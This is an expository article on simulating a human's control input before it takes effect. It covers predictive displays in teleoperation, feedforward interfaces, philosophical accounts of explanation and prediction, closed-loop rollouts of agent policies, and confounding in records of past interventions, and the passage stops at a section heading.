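# Simulating the effect of a human's control input before it is applied

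## What is a preview of a control input, and why is it an explanation?

A preview of a control input is a simulation of what would happen if a person gave a machine a certain instruction, shown to that person before the instruction takes effect. For example, a warehouse operator may want to close an aisle because of a spill. The operator knows that the robot that carries stock through the aisle will respect the closure, but the robot picks its own routes, so the operator cannot tell what it will do instead. It might take the next aisle, where people are packing, cut through the loading bay, or wait at the barrier with its load until the aisle reopens. Without a simulation, the operator can only find out by closing the aisle and watching.

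Such simulations are called predictive displays in the remote operation of machines, feedforward in interface design, "what if" queries in explainable AI, dry runs in programming, and simulation-in-the-loop in some recent work on language-model agents. These terms differ somewhat in meaning, and many of the systems they describe simulate the machine's own next action, not the effect of anything the person does.

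The robot is an agent, a system that chooses its own actions over many steps towards a goal. Its policy is the programmed or learned rule by which it picks its next action from what it observes. Control engineers call this a controller, which *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. A control input is anything a person does to change the agent's behaviour.

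To simulate its effect, a computer needs an environment model, which is a program or learned model that predicts how the agent's surroundings change after an action. (When the model comes from data, the usual name is world model.) Write s for the state of the warehouse, π for the policy and f for the environment model, and suppose for simplicity that the robot sees the whole state. Then the simulation repeats two steps:

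a(t) = π(s(t)), s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A rollout is a simulated run forward from the present state, in which the policy repeatedly picks an action and the environment model returns the next state. The baseline is the rollout in which the person does nothing. The control effect is the difference between the outcomes with the control input and those of the baseline. By comparing the two runs, an operator can see, for example, how much later an order would leave.

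An open-loop preview assumes that the machine carries out the command as given, while a closed-loop preview also simulates how the agent's policy responds to the command. An open-loop preview is enough for a crane that moves exactly as its joystick moves. It is nearly useless for the closed aisle, since it shows an aisle with no robot in it, which the operator already knew. To show where the robot goes instead, the preview must simulate the policy choosing new actions as the simulated surroundings change.

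The operator wants a safe warehouse, and a robot can obey every instruction without providing one. For example, it could stay out of a closed aisle but park across a fire door. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than as power over something else. On this account, control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A preview belongs just before the intervention, while the operator can still change the decision.

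### The kinds of control input

What a preview has to predict depends on what the person does.

- *Stop.* A halted agent still takes up room and leaves a task half done. The preview has to predict where the machine comes to rest and what the interruption does to everything around it. A robot that halts at a crossing blocks the crossing.
- *Takeover.* The person drives the machine directly, and for that stretch the policy plays no part. The preview needs the physics of the machine, and then it needs the policy after all, to predict what the agent does from the position in which the person hands it back.
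- *Steering command.* This is a nudge or a waypoint. On a machine that obeys literally, the preview predicts motion. On an agent that goes on choosing, it also has to predict whether the policy will undo the correction a moment later.
- *Constraint.* A constraint removes some options and leaves the choice among the rest to the agent. The closed aisle is one. The preview has to predict the substitute.
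- *New goal.* The preview has to predict the steps the agent will take towards the goal, most of which the person never mentioned, and what becomes of the old task.
- *Approval.* The agent proposes an action and waits for a yes or a no. Both answers need a rollout, because refusal is a control input too: the agent may drop the matter, or try for the same result by another route.
- *Internal edit.* Someone changes the agent's parameters, its stored memory or the signals inside its network. The edit acts in every situation the agent meets while it is in place, so a preview has to cover situations far from the one that prompted it. No single rollout can do that.

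### What a preview is not

An explanation of why an agent acted covers one past choice, made in circumstances that may not recur. An operator who gets a good explanation of why the robot went through the loading bay yesterday may still not know what closing an aisle would do today.

A display of the agent's own plan shows only the baseline, which is what will happen if the operator does not intervene. For example, a line on the floor map can mark the robot's intended route, but the operator has to guess how the route would change after a closure. Many agents also simulate candidate actions before choosing one, as a chess program tries out moves. A preview may need the same machinery, but these simulations cover the agent's options, not the operator's, and the operator does not see them.

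A confirmation prompt such as "Close this aisle?", with yes and no options, guards against accidental inputs. It doesn't show what closing the aisle would do, so an operator who was unsure before the prompt appeared is just as unsure afterwards.

The word "simulate" can be confusing because in research on explanation it often means prediction by whoever receives the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026), for example, counts an explanation as useful if it helps a user or a piece of code predict a language model's behaviour on related inputs.

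### The case for calling a forecast an explanation

An explanation normally comes after an event and answers "why?", while a preview comes before it and answers "what then?". The classic argument that these are the same sort of thing comes from the philosophy of science. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) describes an explanation as an argument whose premises are statements of particular conditions, C1 to Ck, and general laws, L1 to Lr, and whose conclusion, E, describes the event. E must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must require the laws, and the premises must be testable and true.

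"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" opens with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, and the column sinks because the expanding glass makes more room for it. Then the mercury warms up and rises because it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the dip. Explanation and prediction therefore have the same form, and the paper calls the difference between them "of a pragmatic character". We explain the dip when we know it happened and look for premises that imply it, and we predict it when we have the premises and derive it from them.

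A rollout fits the form well. The present state supplies the conditions, the policy and the environment model stand in for the laws, and the simulated outcome is E. A rollout also shares a weakness that Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, pointed out in astronomy. A forecast of where Mars will be needs both facts about the present and the premise that no unexpected comet hits Mars in the meantime. A preview of the closed aisle likewise needs the premise that nobody leaves a pallet in the loading bay.

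In the same work, Hempel split the thesis into two halves. The first holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel defended it against critics including the philosopher Michael Scriven, whose example was paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes but few people with syphilis develop. Scriven argued that the earlier infection explains a case of paresis, even though we could not have predicted it. Hempel replied that the infection alone does not explain the paresis. If it did, buying a ticket would explain winning the Irish sweepstakes. The second half holds that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, which Hempel left as an open question. The case for previews depends on this second half, because a preview is a prediction.

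Hempel worried that measles might be a counterexample to the thesis. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, appear before the other symptoms, so a doctor can predict the fever from them, but nobody would say that the patient has a fever because of the spots. Hempel was not sure that this refuted the thesis. He suggested that injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the full disease, in which case no law would connect the spots to the disease.

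Other counterexamples are harder to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the standard ones. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow's length. One can just as validly derive the height from the shadow and the angle, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. In another example, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. This follows soundly from the fact that no man who takes the pills gets pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant, and the derivation fails to explain the outcome for the same reason as the one about the pole's height, which is that it leaves out the cause.

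Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) treats an explanatory relationship as one that people could in principle use for manipulation and control. The test is an intervention on X, meaning a change from outside that affects Y only through X and isn't correlated with Y's other causes. In Woodward's barometer example, air pressure both moves the dial and brings on storms, so the dial predicts storms well. But if someone nails the dial to a reading chosen by a random number generator, its reading no longer predicts them. The relationship between dial and storm is therefore useful for prediction but not for control.

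A preview can mistake correlation for causation in the same way. Suppose every past aisle closure in a warehouse happened at night, when few orders were waiting. A world model trained on the warehouse's records may link closed aisles with short queues. If it does, its forecasts for the night shift will still be accurate, but it will wrongly predict short queues when an operator considers closing an aisle at noon. An accurate forecast is therefore not enough to explain what happens when a person intervenes.

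In Woodward's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation needs a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and an actual value, C = c, from which the outcome follows. Woodward adds to Hempel's scheme the condition that the generalisation must also give the value E would take if C were different. An explanation then answers what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The operator's question is of this kind, except that it comes before the event and the operator is the one who would make things different.

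A preview with a baseline shows what difference a control input makes. Its two rollouts start from the same state and differ only in that input, so within the model the input counts as an intervention, and any difference in outcome is due to it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes its definition of an explanation, "an assignment of causal responsibility", from a survey of the field, along with the finding that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The preview meets this definition by attributing the difference to the input, and the baseline provides the contrast people look for.

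Forecasts can even be easier to check than explanations given after the fact. Hempel called some explanations self-evidencing because they rely on the event they explain as evidence. For example, we might explain a killing by the killer's jealousy, when only the killing shows that the jealousy was strong enough to drive him to it. Hempel did not think such explanations were circular, but they are hard to check. An explanation of an agent's past behaviour can have the same problem. A preview is made before the behaviour occurs, so the behaviour can prove it wrong.

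### The objection that a preview leaves out the why

The operator runs the preview and sees the robot head for the loading bay. The preview doesn't show whether the robot is taking the shortest route, has learned to keep away from people, or has some quirk from its training that nobody has noticed. Philosophers who think that to explain something is to describe its mechanism would say that the operator has learned what the robot will do but not why. The encyclopedia's entry on causal approaches illustrates their point with a drug trial, which can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how it works.

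The natural reply is to run more previews. The operator can take the packers out of the simulated aisle and close the first aisle again. If the robot now goes that way, the packers made the difference. The operator can then close the loading bay as well and see whether the robot waits or turns back. Each comparison changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, and after a few of them the operator knows a good deal about what the robot's route depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate the general point with a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser according to a simple formula with an error term. The formula is far from a law of nature, but it still explains the plant's height, provided it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have been with more of either.

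On this view, some explanations are better than others. According to Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, the basic version of Woodward's account ranks explanations by how many what-if questions they answer. A single preview answers one question, so it ranks below a simulator that the operator can query repeatedly. Franklin-Hall's concern is that this standard gives high-level explanations no credit for being high-level. The same problem arises in the warehouse, where the standard favours the full simulator over the rule "it avoids people", even though the rule may be more useful in the middle of a shift.

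The reply seems right for steering. Someone deciding whether to close an aisle needs to know what the route depends on, and comparisons can show this if the simulation tracks causes. But they don't reveal the mechanism, so an engineer who has to repair the policy still needs to examine its internals.

### From "what if" to feedforward

Researchers in human-computer interaction came to the same question through practical work. In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University were studying context-aware applications, programs that sense a user's situation and act on it without a command, such as a phone that silences itself when its owner is in conversation. They sorted the questions users might ask about such a program, including why it did something, why it didn't do something else, how to get it to do a certain thing, and what it would do if circumstances changed. In *Design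 of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) used eight question types, including "What If".

In an early experiment by Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami, answers to "why" and "why not" improved people's understanding the most, while answers to "what if" and "how to" added little to either understanding or trust. This is evidence against using "what if" answers to teach people how a system works, but they may still help someone who is choosing which command to give. These "what if" queries also vary whatever the program senses, which need not include a person's instruction.

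Feedforward is closer to a preview. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an interface's ability to signal what will happen after an interaction. One of its design ideas is a button for connecting a generator to the power grid that gets easier to press as the generator comes into step with the grid. The operator can feel whether this is a good moment to connect, but not what would happen at a bad one, so this is feedforward without a simulation of the outcome.

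Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, apply the idea to systems that produce text and software. In their chatbot design, when the user pauses while typing, an outline of the expected reply appears beside a miniature map of its length. This previews the effect of the user's input, so the user can reword the prompt or delete a paragraph from the map before sending anything. Their design for web agents instead previews the agent's own next action. It highlights the part of the page the agent is reading and shows a ghostly cursor where the agent will click next. A user can drag the cursor elsewhere, but the design does not simulate what the agent would do after that. Min and Xia present these designs to start a discussion and report no trial with users.

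A formal standard, IEEE 7001-2021, also covers "what if" questions. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems in levels, with separate scales for users and for groups such as accident investigators. One level on the users' scale requires a brief, immediate explanation, on request, of what the system has just done. The next level requires the same kind of explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, so it covers the operator's question about a closed aisle. But the requirement is limited to the system's own behavior, not the consequences for the warehouse, and it doesn't include a baseline or a check before a pending command is applied. A developer could meet it with a sentence of text, without running a simulation.

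Most research on explainable AI is not closely tied to the operator's problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most explanation methods "do not specify a well-defined object of control". The methods reveal something about a model but leave unspecified what can be changed, who may change it, and within what limits. They add that explanations without control can frustrate users, and that meaningful control may not be possible without explanations.

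The complaint is a judgement, though their surveys lend it some support. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as including a study with users. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners, 38% of whom said they had trouble fitting explanations into their work. That sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

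A preview meets the central complaint by construction, because its object of control is the input the person is about to give. It still matters who may change what. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast a developer, who can alter a model's parameters or training data, with an expert in the field of use, who may want to impose a safety constraint but has no authority to retrain the model. The warehouse operator is in the expert's position and can only close aisles, so even an accurate preview of what retraining the robot would do is of no use to them.

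## How is a command previewed on a machine that carries it out directly?

A crane on a joystick, a manually steered submarine and a robot arm that copies its operator's hand make no choices of their own. To preview a command on such a machine, a computer can drop the policy from the rollout and put the person's command, u, in its place:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)).

When a machine carries out commands directly, the environment model f only has to describe how the machine moves. This is the simplest form of open-loop preview, and engineers have worked on it since the 1950s. They needed it because people find a heavy or distant machine hard to steer, even one that carries out every command exactly.

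### Why operators overshoot, or move and wait

Suppose an operator on Earth drives a rover on the Moon. *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest possible round trip for a signal as 2.56 seconds. When the operator sees the rover reach a line and presses stop, the picture is already 1.28 seconds old, and the command takes another 1.28 seconds to arrive. A rover moving at 0.2 metres per second therefore stops about half a metre past the line. To stop it on the line, the operator has to press stop while the rover still appears to be short of the line, by a distance that depends on its speed.

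Inertia causes the same trouble even when there is no delay. A spacecraft that drifts towards a target at speed v and can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. If the pilot brakes Δt seconds late, the craft comes to rest vΔt beyond the target. With an instrument that shows only the present position and speed, the pilot must work out mentally where the craft will stop. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, compares the pilot's problem to throwing a ball. People tend to throw hard at a target, which shortens the flight and leaves less of it to predict.

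Operators who can't predict the machine well enough often give up on continuous control. They make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next one. Ferrell described this "move and wait" strategy in experiments in the 1960s. It keeps the machine stable, but the operator has to wait for a full signal round trip with every movement, so twenty movements on the Moon would add about 51 seconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, reports that people change strategy at a delay of 1.5 to 2 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, its subjects began to move and pause, which took longer but kept them on the path they were tracing. When the experimenters imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially, and some subjects failed to finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

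### How a predictive display works

A predictive display takes over the mental prediction. The usual method, which Warner traces to a 1953 proposal by Ziebolz and Paynter, repeats four steps:

1. The computer reads the machine's present state, or the latest report of it.
2. It starts a motion model from that state, feeds in the command, and runs the model faster than real time.
3. It draws the result on the operator's screen, as a path or as one or more future positions.
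4. When new measurements arrive, it resets the model to the measured state and starts again.

The motion model can be very simple. For a rover with two driven wheels, Cardinaels and colleagues compute the forward speed as v = (v_L + v_R)/2 and the rate of turn as ω = (v_R − v_L)/d, where v_L and v_R are the left and right wheel speeds and d is the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 0.3 metres apart and the left and right wheels move at 0.10 and 0.12 metres per second, the rover will travel about 28 centimetres in the next 2.56 seconds and turn about 10 degrees to the left. The computer adds up many small steps like this and draws the curve over the video.

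Step four keeps errors from accumulating, which is one reason a rough model can be good enough. Warner cites two early studies, by Bernotat and by Kelley, in which inaccurate predictions still gave better control than no prediction. Kelley also found that a less accurate model reduced how far ahead the display could usefully predict, and that people took longer to learn to control the vehicle. The direction of the error matters too. In a study of automatic aircraft landing by Chestnut, Sollecito and Troutman, a model that responded faster than the aircraft caused overshoots, while a slower model made the whole system as slow as the model.

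The designer also has to make an assumption about what the person will do during the predicted interval. The easiest is that the present command stays in force, but a one-minute forecast made this way can mislead when the manoeuvre needs constant adjustment. In Kelley's simulated submarine task, a display based on the assumption that the operator would return the control to zero after a short lag worked better than other simple forms. The subjects could also adjust the prediction span, and they shortened it as the submarine went faster.

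### Watching a command and trying one out

Warner distinguishes displays by the command they feed to the model. In on-line prediction, the model receives the same command as the real machine, so an operator who wants to know what a sharper turn would do has to briefly turn more sharply and watch the predicted path bend. In exploratory prediction, the operator gives a command to the model alone, adjusts it until the predicted result looks right, and only then applies it to the machine. The operator can therefore reject a command before the machine carries out any of it.

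Previewing a command without carrying it out is more useful when trying it on the machine does harm or uses up fuel. Warner notes that on-line prediction would be a bad way to control the pitch of an aircraft, since even brief, abrupt movements disturb the passengers and may strain the structure. McCoy and Frost studied a simulated space rendezvous in which the aim was to save fuel. With on-line prediction, every experiment with the thrusters burned fuel. Displays that predicted the effect of a hypothetical command cut fuel use by 16% to 30% compared with on-line prediction.

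Warner's own experiment used a task in which trials cost less. Subjects had to bring a simulated object to rest at a target as quickly as possible, using a control that could only push one way, push the other way or do nothing. The hard part was choosing when to reverse the push. With exploratory prediction, subjects timed the reversal equally accurately however the experimenter changed the object's dynamics, and they did nearly as well with on-line prediction. With an ordinary display, their performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads.

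Air traffic controllers use a form of exploratory prediction called trial planning. A controller who is considering a new route or altitude for an aircraft enters the change as a trial, without sending it to the pilot. The computer predicts the resulting flight path, compares it with the predicted paths of surrounding traffic, and flags any aircraft that would come too close. The controller can then issue the change, alter it or drop it. Although a pilot carries out the change, the preview is still open-loop because it assumes the pilot will fly as instructed.

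Warner also described "supervisory prediction" for a machine under automatic control. The fast model then includes the automatic controller as well as the vehicle. This is an early form of the closed-loop preview covered in the next section.

### The phantom robot

Remote manipulation made it possible to draw the prediction onto the scene. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a line drawing of a robot arm laid over delayed video. The same signals drive the real arm and a computer model of it, so the drawing moves at once and the arm in the video follows one round trip later. If the operator pauses for that long, the two coincide.

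Sheridan reports that for delays of 1 to 3 seconds, this display reduced completion times on a variety of tasks "by 50-150 percent". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the percentages are probably the time saved divided by the time taken with the display. If so, the display cut completion times by between a third and three fifths.

In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the line drawing with a detailed graphic model of a PUMA industrial arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The operator steers this phantom without delay against a still picture of the task, and the real arm repeats its motion later. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance during free motion when the delay was long. The experiment also showed that a single camera picture gives poor information about depth, and Bejczy and colleagues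 concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display.

The phantom must line up with the real arm on the screen. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy describe how an operator clicks on points of the arm in the camera picture and on the matching points of the graphic model. From six or more pairs, the computer works out the camera's position and orientation and draws the phantom to match. The researchers expected round-trip delays of 2 to 8 seconds for a robot in low Earth orbit, because signals pass through several satellites and ground stations. They recommended the display for free movement in surroundings that hardly change. For contact and insertion, they turned to a different technique, which makes the robot's hand yield under force.

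A phantom still works like on-line prediction, because the real arm receives each command as the operator gives it. By the time the operator sees the phantom strike a panel, the command is already on its way to the real arm. The laboratory therefore built a separate preview mode that sent nothing to the robot. The operator could rehearse a movement on the graphic arm, record it, play it back and choose whether to send it. Kim and colleagues preferred manual control for steps involving contact, since they did not trust the calibration of the scene enough to replay recorded ones.

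The 2026 experiment by Cardinaels and colleagues shows which part of the prediction helps. Twenty-four people with no experience of remote robots drove a simulated rover over lunar terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds. Each person used the delayed video alone and with each of three additions:

- a timeline showing when each command would take effect;
- the predicted path;
- the predicted path with a band around it for the largest deviation that rough ground could cause.

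The path shortened task times, lowered reported mental load and reduced moving and waiting. The band lowered reported load without significantly improving performance, and the timeline had no measurable effect. The participants evidently gained little from knowing when a command would arrive unless they could also see where it would take the rover. The path is another example of a rough model that helped, since it ignored wheel slip and slopes, which both affected the simulated rover.

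### Driving a virtual arm before the real one

Exploratory prediction has since become cheap enough for ordinary robotics laboratories. *TelePreview* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for demonstrating tasks to a robot so that it can learn from the recordings. The operator wears motion sensors and gloves, which together with a camera cost about $1,000. When the operator presses a foot pedal, the real arm stops and a virtual arm, drawn over the camera picture, follows the operator's movements. When the operator releases the pedal, the virtual arm disappears and the real arm moves to the virtual arm's final pose.

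The system simulates the human's input after translating it for the robot. The glove measures 27 joint angles but the robot's hand has only 16 joints, so an operator can't easily guess what shape the robot's fingers will take. A neural network also corrects poses in which the fingers would collide with each other.

The preview covers only the final pose. A motion planner chooses the real arm's route to that pose and ignores any detours the operator made with the virtual arm. An operator who steers the virtual arm around a cup therefore can't assume the real arm will go around it too. After reaching the pose, the real arm follows the operator's live movements without a preview until the operator presses the pedal again.

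Guo and colleagues tested the preview with five people who had never operated a robot remotely. The table gives the share of successful attempts and the average duration of the successful ones.

| Task | Success without preview | Success with preview | Seconds without preview | Seconds with preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.6 | 1.0 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Hang a spoon on a peg | 0.6 | 1.0 | 29.3 | 30.8 |
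| Pour beans | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43.2 | 36.1 |
| Rotate a box | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 19.1 |
| Stack cups | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.5 | 18.9 |

Average success across the five tasks rose from 64% to 92%. Guo and colleagues write that success rose on every task, but their own figures show a fall for pouring. Users repeated each task ten times, and if each figure rests on ten attempts in all, the fall amounts to one extra failure. Hanging the spoon took slightly longer. Guo and colleagues timed the recorded demonstration, and it is unclear whether this includes the time users spent moving the virtual arm.

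The preview helped most with the hand that had the most joints to control. In the pick-and-place task, it saved 10 seconds with the 16-joint hand, 2.6 seconds with a simple two-jaw gripper and 1.5 seconds with a suction gripper. New users also reported less mental and physical effort with the preview and felt ready to start sooner. There were only five new users, so these results are encouraging but too limited to show how large the benefit is.

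### Can a video model draw the prediction?

A phantom arm moves through a frozen picture, which is acceptable in a laboratory but dangerous on a road, where other vehicles keep moving during the delay. A video-generation model could in principle predict the whole scene. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated driving, with no extra training for the task. The models received up to nine recent camera frames and generated the next eight, about half a second of video at 15 frames per second.

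No model was close to real time. Video at 15 frames per second leaves 0.067 seconds to generate each frame, but the models took between 1.3 and 3.9 seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card. Even the fastest needed more than ten seconds to generate half a second of video, so its forecast would have been long out of date when it appeared.

The fastest model, Stable Video Diffusion, was also among the least accurate, with an average pixel error of about 79 on a scale from 0 to 255 at the lower resolution. The most accurate, the smaller version of LTX-Video, had an average error of 11.6 at the higher resolution and took 3.2 seconds per frame. A larger version of LTX-Video was slower and less accurate. Khalil and Kwon did not optimise the models for speed, so the test rules out only these five models as released. They also did not test the simplest alternative, continuing to show the last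 frame, which might do fairly well over half a second of slow driving.

For previews, a more basic problem than speed is that these models predict from past frames alone and never receive the operator's command. If the operator turns the wheel, the forecast can't change until the camera has recorded the turn. The benchmark therefore tests a forecast of how the scene will continue, which is close to a baseline, rather than a simulation of the human's input. To compare braking with swerving, a driver would need a model that also takes steering and brake commands as inputs.

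### When software changes the command

In shared control, software adjusts the operator's command before the machine carries it out, for example to guide a gripper onto a handle. A preview of the raw command is then wrong even if the motion model is perfect. A common scheme blends two commands:

u = (1 − α) u_person + α u_software,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the software's command. Suppose an operator moves a gripper 10 centimetres to the left, while the software has inferred that the operator wants a cup 5 centimetres to the right. With α at 0.6, the gripper moves 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 centimetre to the left. A preview of the operator's command alone would have shown it 9 centimetres away from there.

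Penco, Momose and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* that many systems give the software's commands more weight as the robot approaches the inferred goal, because a wrong guess about the goal becomes less likely. Some systems instead guide the operator's hand with forces. The robot then obeys only the operator's input, so a preview of that input remains correct.

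Penco and colleagues built a preview of assisted motions for Nadia, a humanoid robot with 31 joints. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and begins a movement, such as reaching for a door handle. The software identifies the task from roughly the first quarter or third of the movement, then computes how to complete it using earlier demonstrations and the position of the handle. A grey ghost of the robot performs the planned motion in the headset, and the operator accepts or rejects it. After accepting, the operator pushes a joystick forward to advance the real robot through the motion and can pause at any point. A yellow ghost shows where the robot should be, so the operator can see if the real robot strays from the plan.

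The operator needs to be able to reject the computed completion because it can be badly off if they start a movement unlike any of the demonstrations. The ghost gives them a chance to notice the error before the robot moves.

In a door-opening test, four experts and four novices each made three attempts with direct control and three with the assistance. Novices succeeded in 58% of attempts under direct control and in all of them with assistance, and their average time fell from 87 to 43 seconds. Experts' success rate rose from 75% to 100%, and their average time fell from 81 to 40 seconds. The assisted attempts included both the software's corrections and the preview, so the test doesn't isolate the preview's contribution. Operators can switch the ghost off, so a further test could separate the two. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*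 (Calvert, 2026), from the same laboratory, lists a preview mode and previews of hand and finger positions among later additions.

Nadia's ghost can match the intended motion because the software computes the whole movement before the operator approves it, and the operator then controls only how fast the robot goes through it. Many shared-control systems instead keep adjusting the motion while the operator steers. Their output depends on commands the operator has not yet given, so a preview has to assume those commands and simulate the software's response to each one.

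## How is the effect computed when the agent goes on deciding for itself?

Shared control is a mild case of a machine that answers commands with choices of its own, and an agent that replans can go much further. To preview a command to such an agent, a computer has to put the policy back into the rollout. The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the present state, s. The copy has to include the agent's memory and current plan as well as the things around it, because the policy may use all of them.
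2. Apply the control input, u, to the copy. For a closed aisle, the computer marks the aisle as closed on the map that the simulated robot reads. For a takeover, it replaces the policy's actions with the person's for as long as the takeover lasts, and then lets the policy resume.
3. Let the policy and the environment model take turns for T steps.
4. Record the outcome, Y. This is a number for whatever the person cares about, such as minutes of delay, or 1 if the robot met somebody on its way and 0 if it didn't.
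5. Run the simulation many times with fresh random draws, since people, orders and sometimes the policy itself vary from run to run, and average the outcomes.
6. Do the same without the input, and subtract.

T has to be long enough for the consequences to appear. A robot turns round at a barrier within seconds, but if an order misses its lorry, the problem may not show up until the evening.

The subtraction in the last step gives the control effect:

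control effect = E[Y | do(u), s] − E[Y | no input, s].

E is the average over all possible futures, which the computer estimates from its runs. The vertical bar means "given", so both averages start from the same present state s. The term do(u) marks the input as an intervention in Woodward's sense, meaning that somebody applies it from outside, whatever the circumstances. As Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, a model carries out a "do" by replacing the one equation that normally sets a variable, leaving every other equation and all the random influences unchanged. In the warehouse, operators normally close an aisle when they see trouble in it, and the preview replaces that habit in the model with the fixed value "closed".

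"No input" needs a definition too, because the person may step in again later. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a single intervention on an AI agent as the difference it makes to the expected final outcome, including everything the agent does afterwards. This effect differs depending on whether later interventions continue at random or stop. For example, closing the first aisle achieves more if the operator will also shut the loading bay as soon as the robot turns towards it than if the operator does nothing further. A preview therefore has to apply the same rule for later inputs to both sets of runs, and the simplest rule is that there are none.

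*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect of one action on an outcome into the part that passes through the agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in their environment. An open-loop preview leaves out the first part.

### Why past interventions are a poor guide

Even a warehouse with good records can't replace simulation by averaging what happened each time an operator closed aisle 4. That average estimates E[Y | u], the expected outcome in cases where a person chose to apply the input. It differs from E[Y | do(u)] because people have reasons for intervening, and those reasons also affect the outcome.

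Suppose a robot arm attempts 1,000 tasks and gets stuck in 100 of them. A stuck arm fails 60% of the time if left alone and 40% of the time if a person takes over. An arm that is working smoothly fails 5% of the time either way. People take over in 90 of the stuck tasks and 10 of the smooth ones. In the records, about 37% of tasks with a takeover fail, compared with less than 6% of tasks without one. A takeover cuts a stuck arm's failures by a third and never does harm, but it looks harmful here because of what statisticians call confounding: people mostly take over when the arm is stuck, and a stuck arm is more likely to fail with or without help.

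In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), people tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot's prospects had levelled off or fallen. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task to measure how promising each situation was. The quality of the robot's action at a single moment hardly differed between steps where people intervened and steps where they didn't. *MILE* (2025) similarly models a supervisor who intervenes when they predict that the robot may fail.

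The participants' corrections were also often worse than the reference policy's actions and did not reliably improve the robot's prospects. A takeover preview that simulates a perfect driver will therefore be too optimistic.

If the records show which tasks were stuck, an analyst can remove the bias by comparing stuck tasks only with each other. Bias can still come from anything the person noticed that the records lack, such as an odd noise or a colleague's shout. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) formally states that the value of a policy under "do" is hard to approximate from the observed data when such unmeasured influences exist, and its proposed method depends on recording additional variables.

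World models trained on these records have the same problem. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), feeding an action into such a model amounts to an intervention ("do") only when the recorded actions carry no information about the world beyond the history the model is given. The night-time aisle closures mentioned earlier fail this condition unless the model is also given the time of day and has examples of daytime closures.

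Randomisation removes the source of the bias. Sawarni and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through simulated conversations. Each time it proposed to use a tool, such as one for cancelling an order, a virtual coin toss determined whether a second model reviewed the proposal first. The toss did not depend on how the conversation was going, so reviewed and unreviewed proposals differed only by chance. From 2,280 of these conversations, the researchers estimated how much each of nine review rules would raise the agent's success rate. They then checked the estimates by running the agent under each rule for 456 new conversations. The measured result fell inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval for eight of the nine rules.

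The effects varied a good deal with the situation. In a second benchmark, a simulated phone, reviewing the agent's calls to its time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points on average, with a confidence interval that included zero. Reviewing only the calls that built a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. Even an unbiased average over past cases can therefore be a poor forecast for the case the operator faces. Few warehouses would agree to close aisles at random, but a simulation can do so without disrupting real work.

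### The closed aisle in numbers

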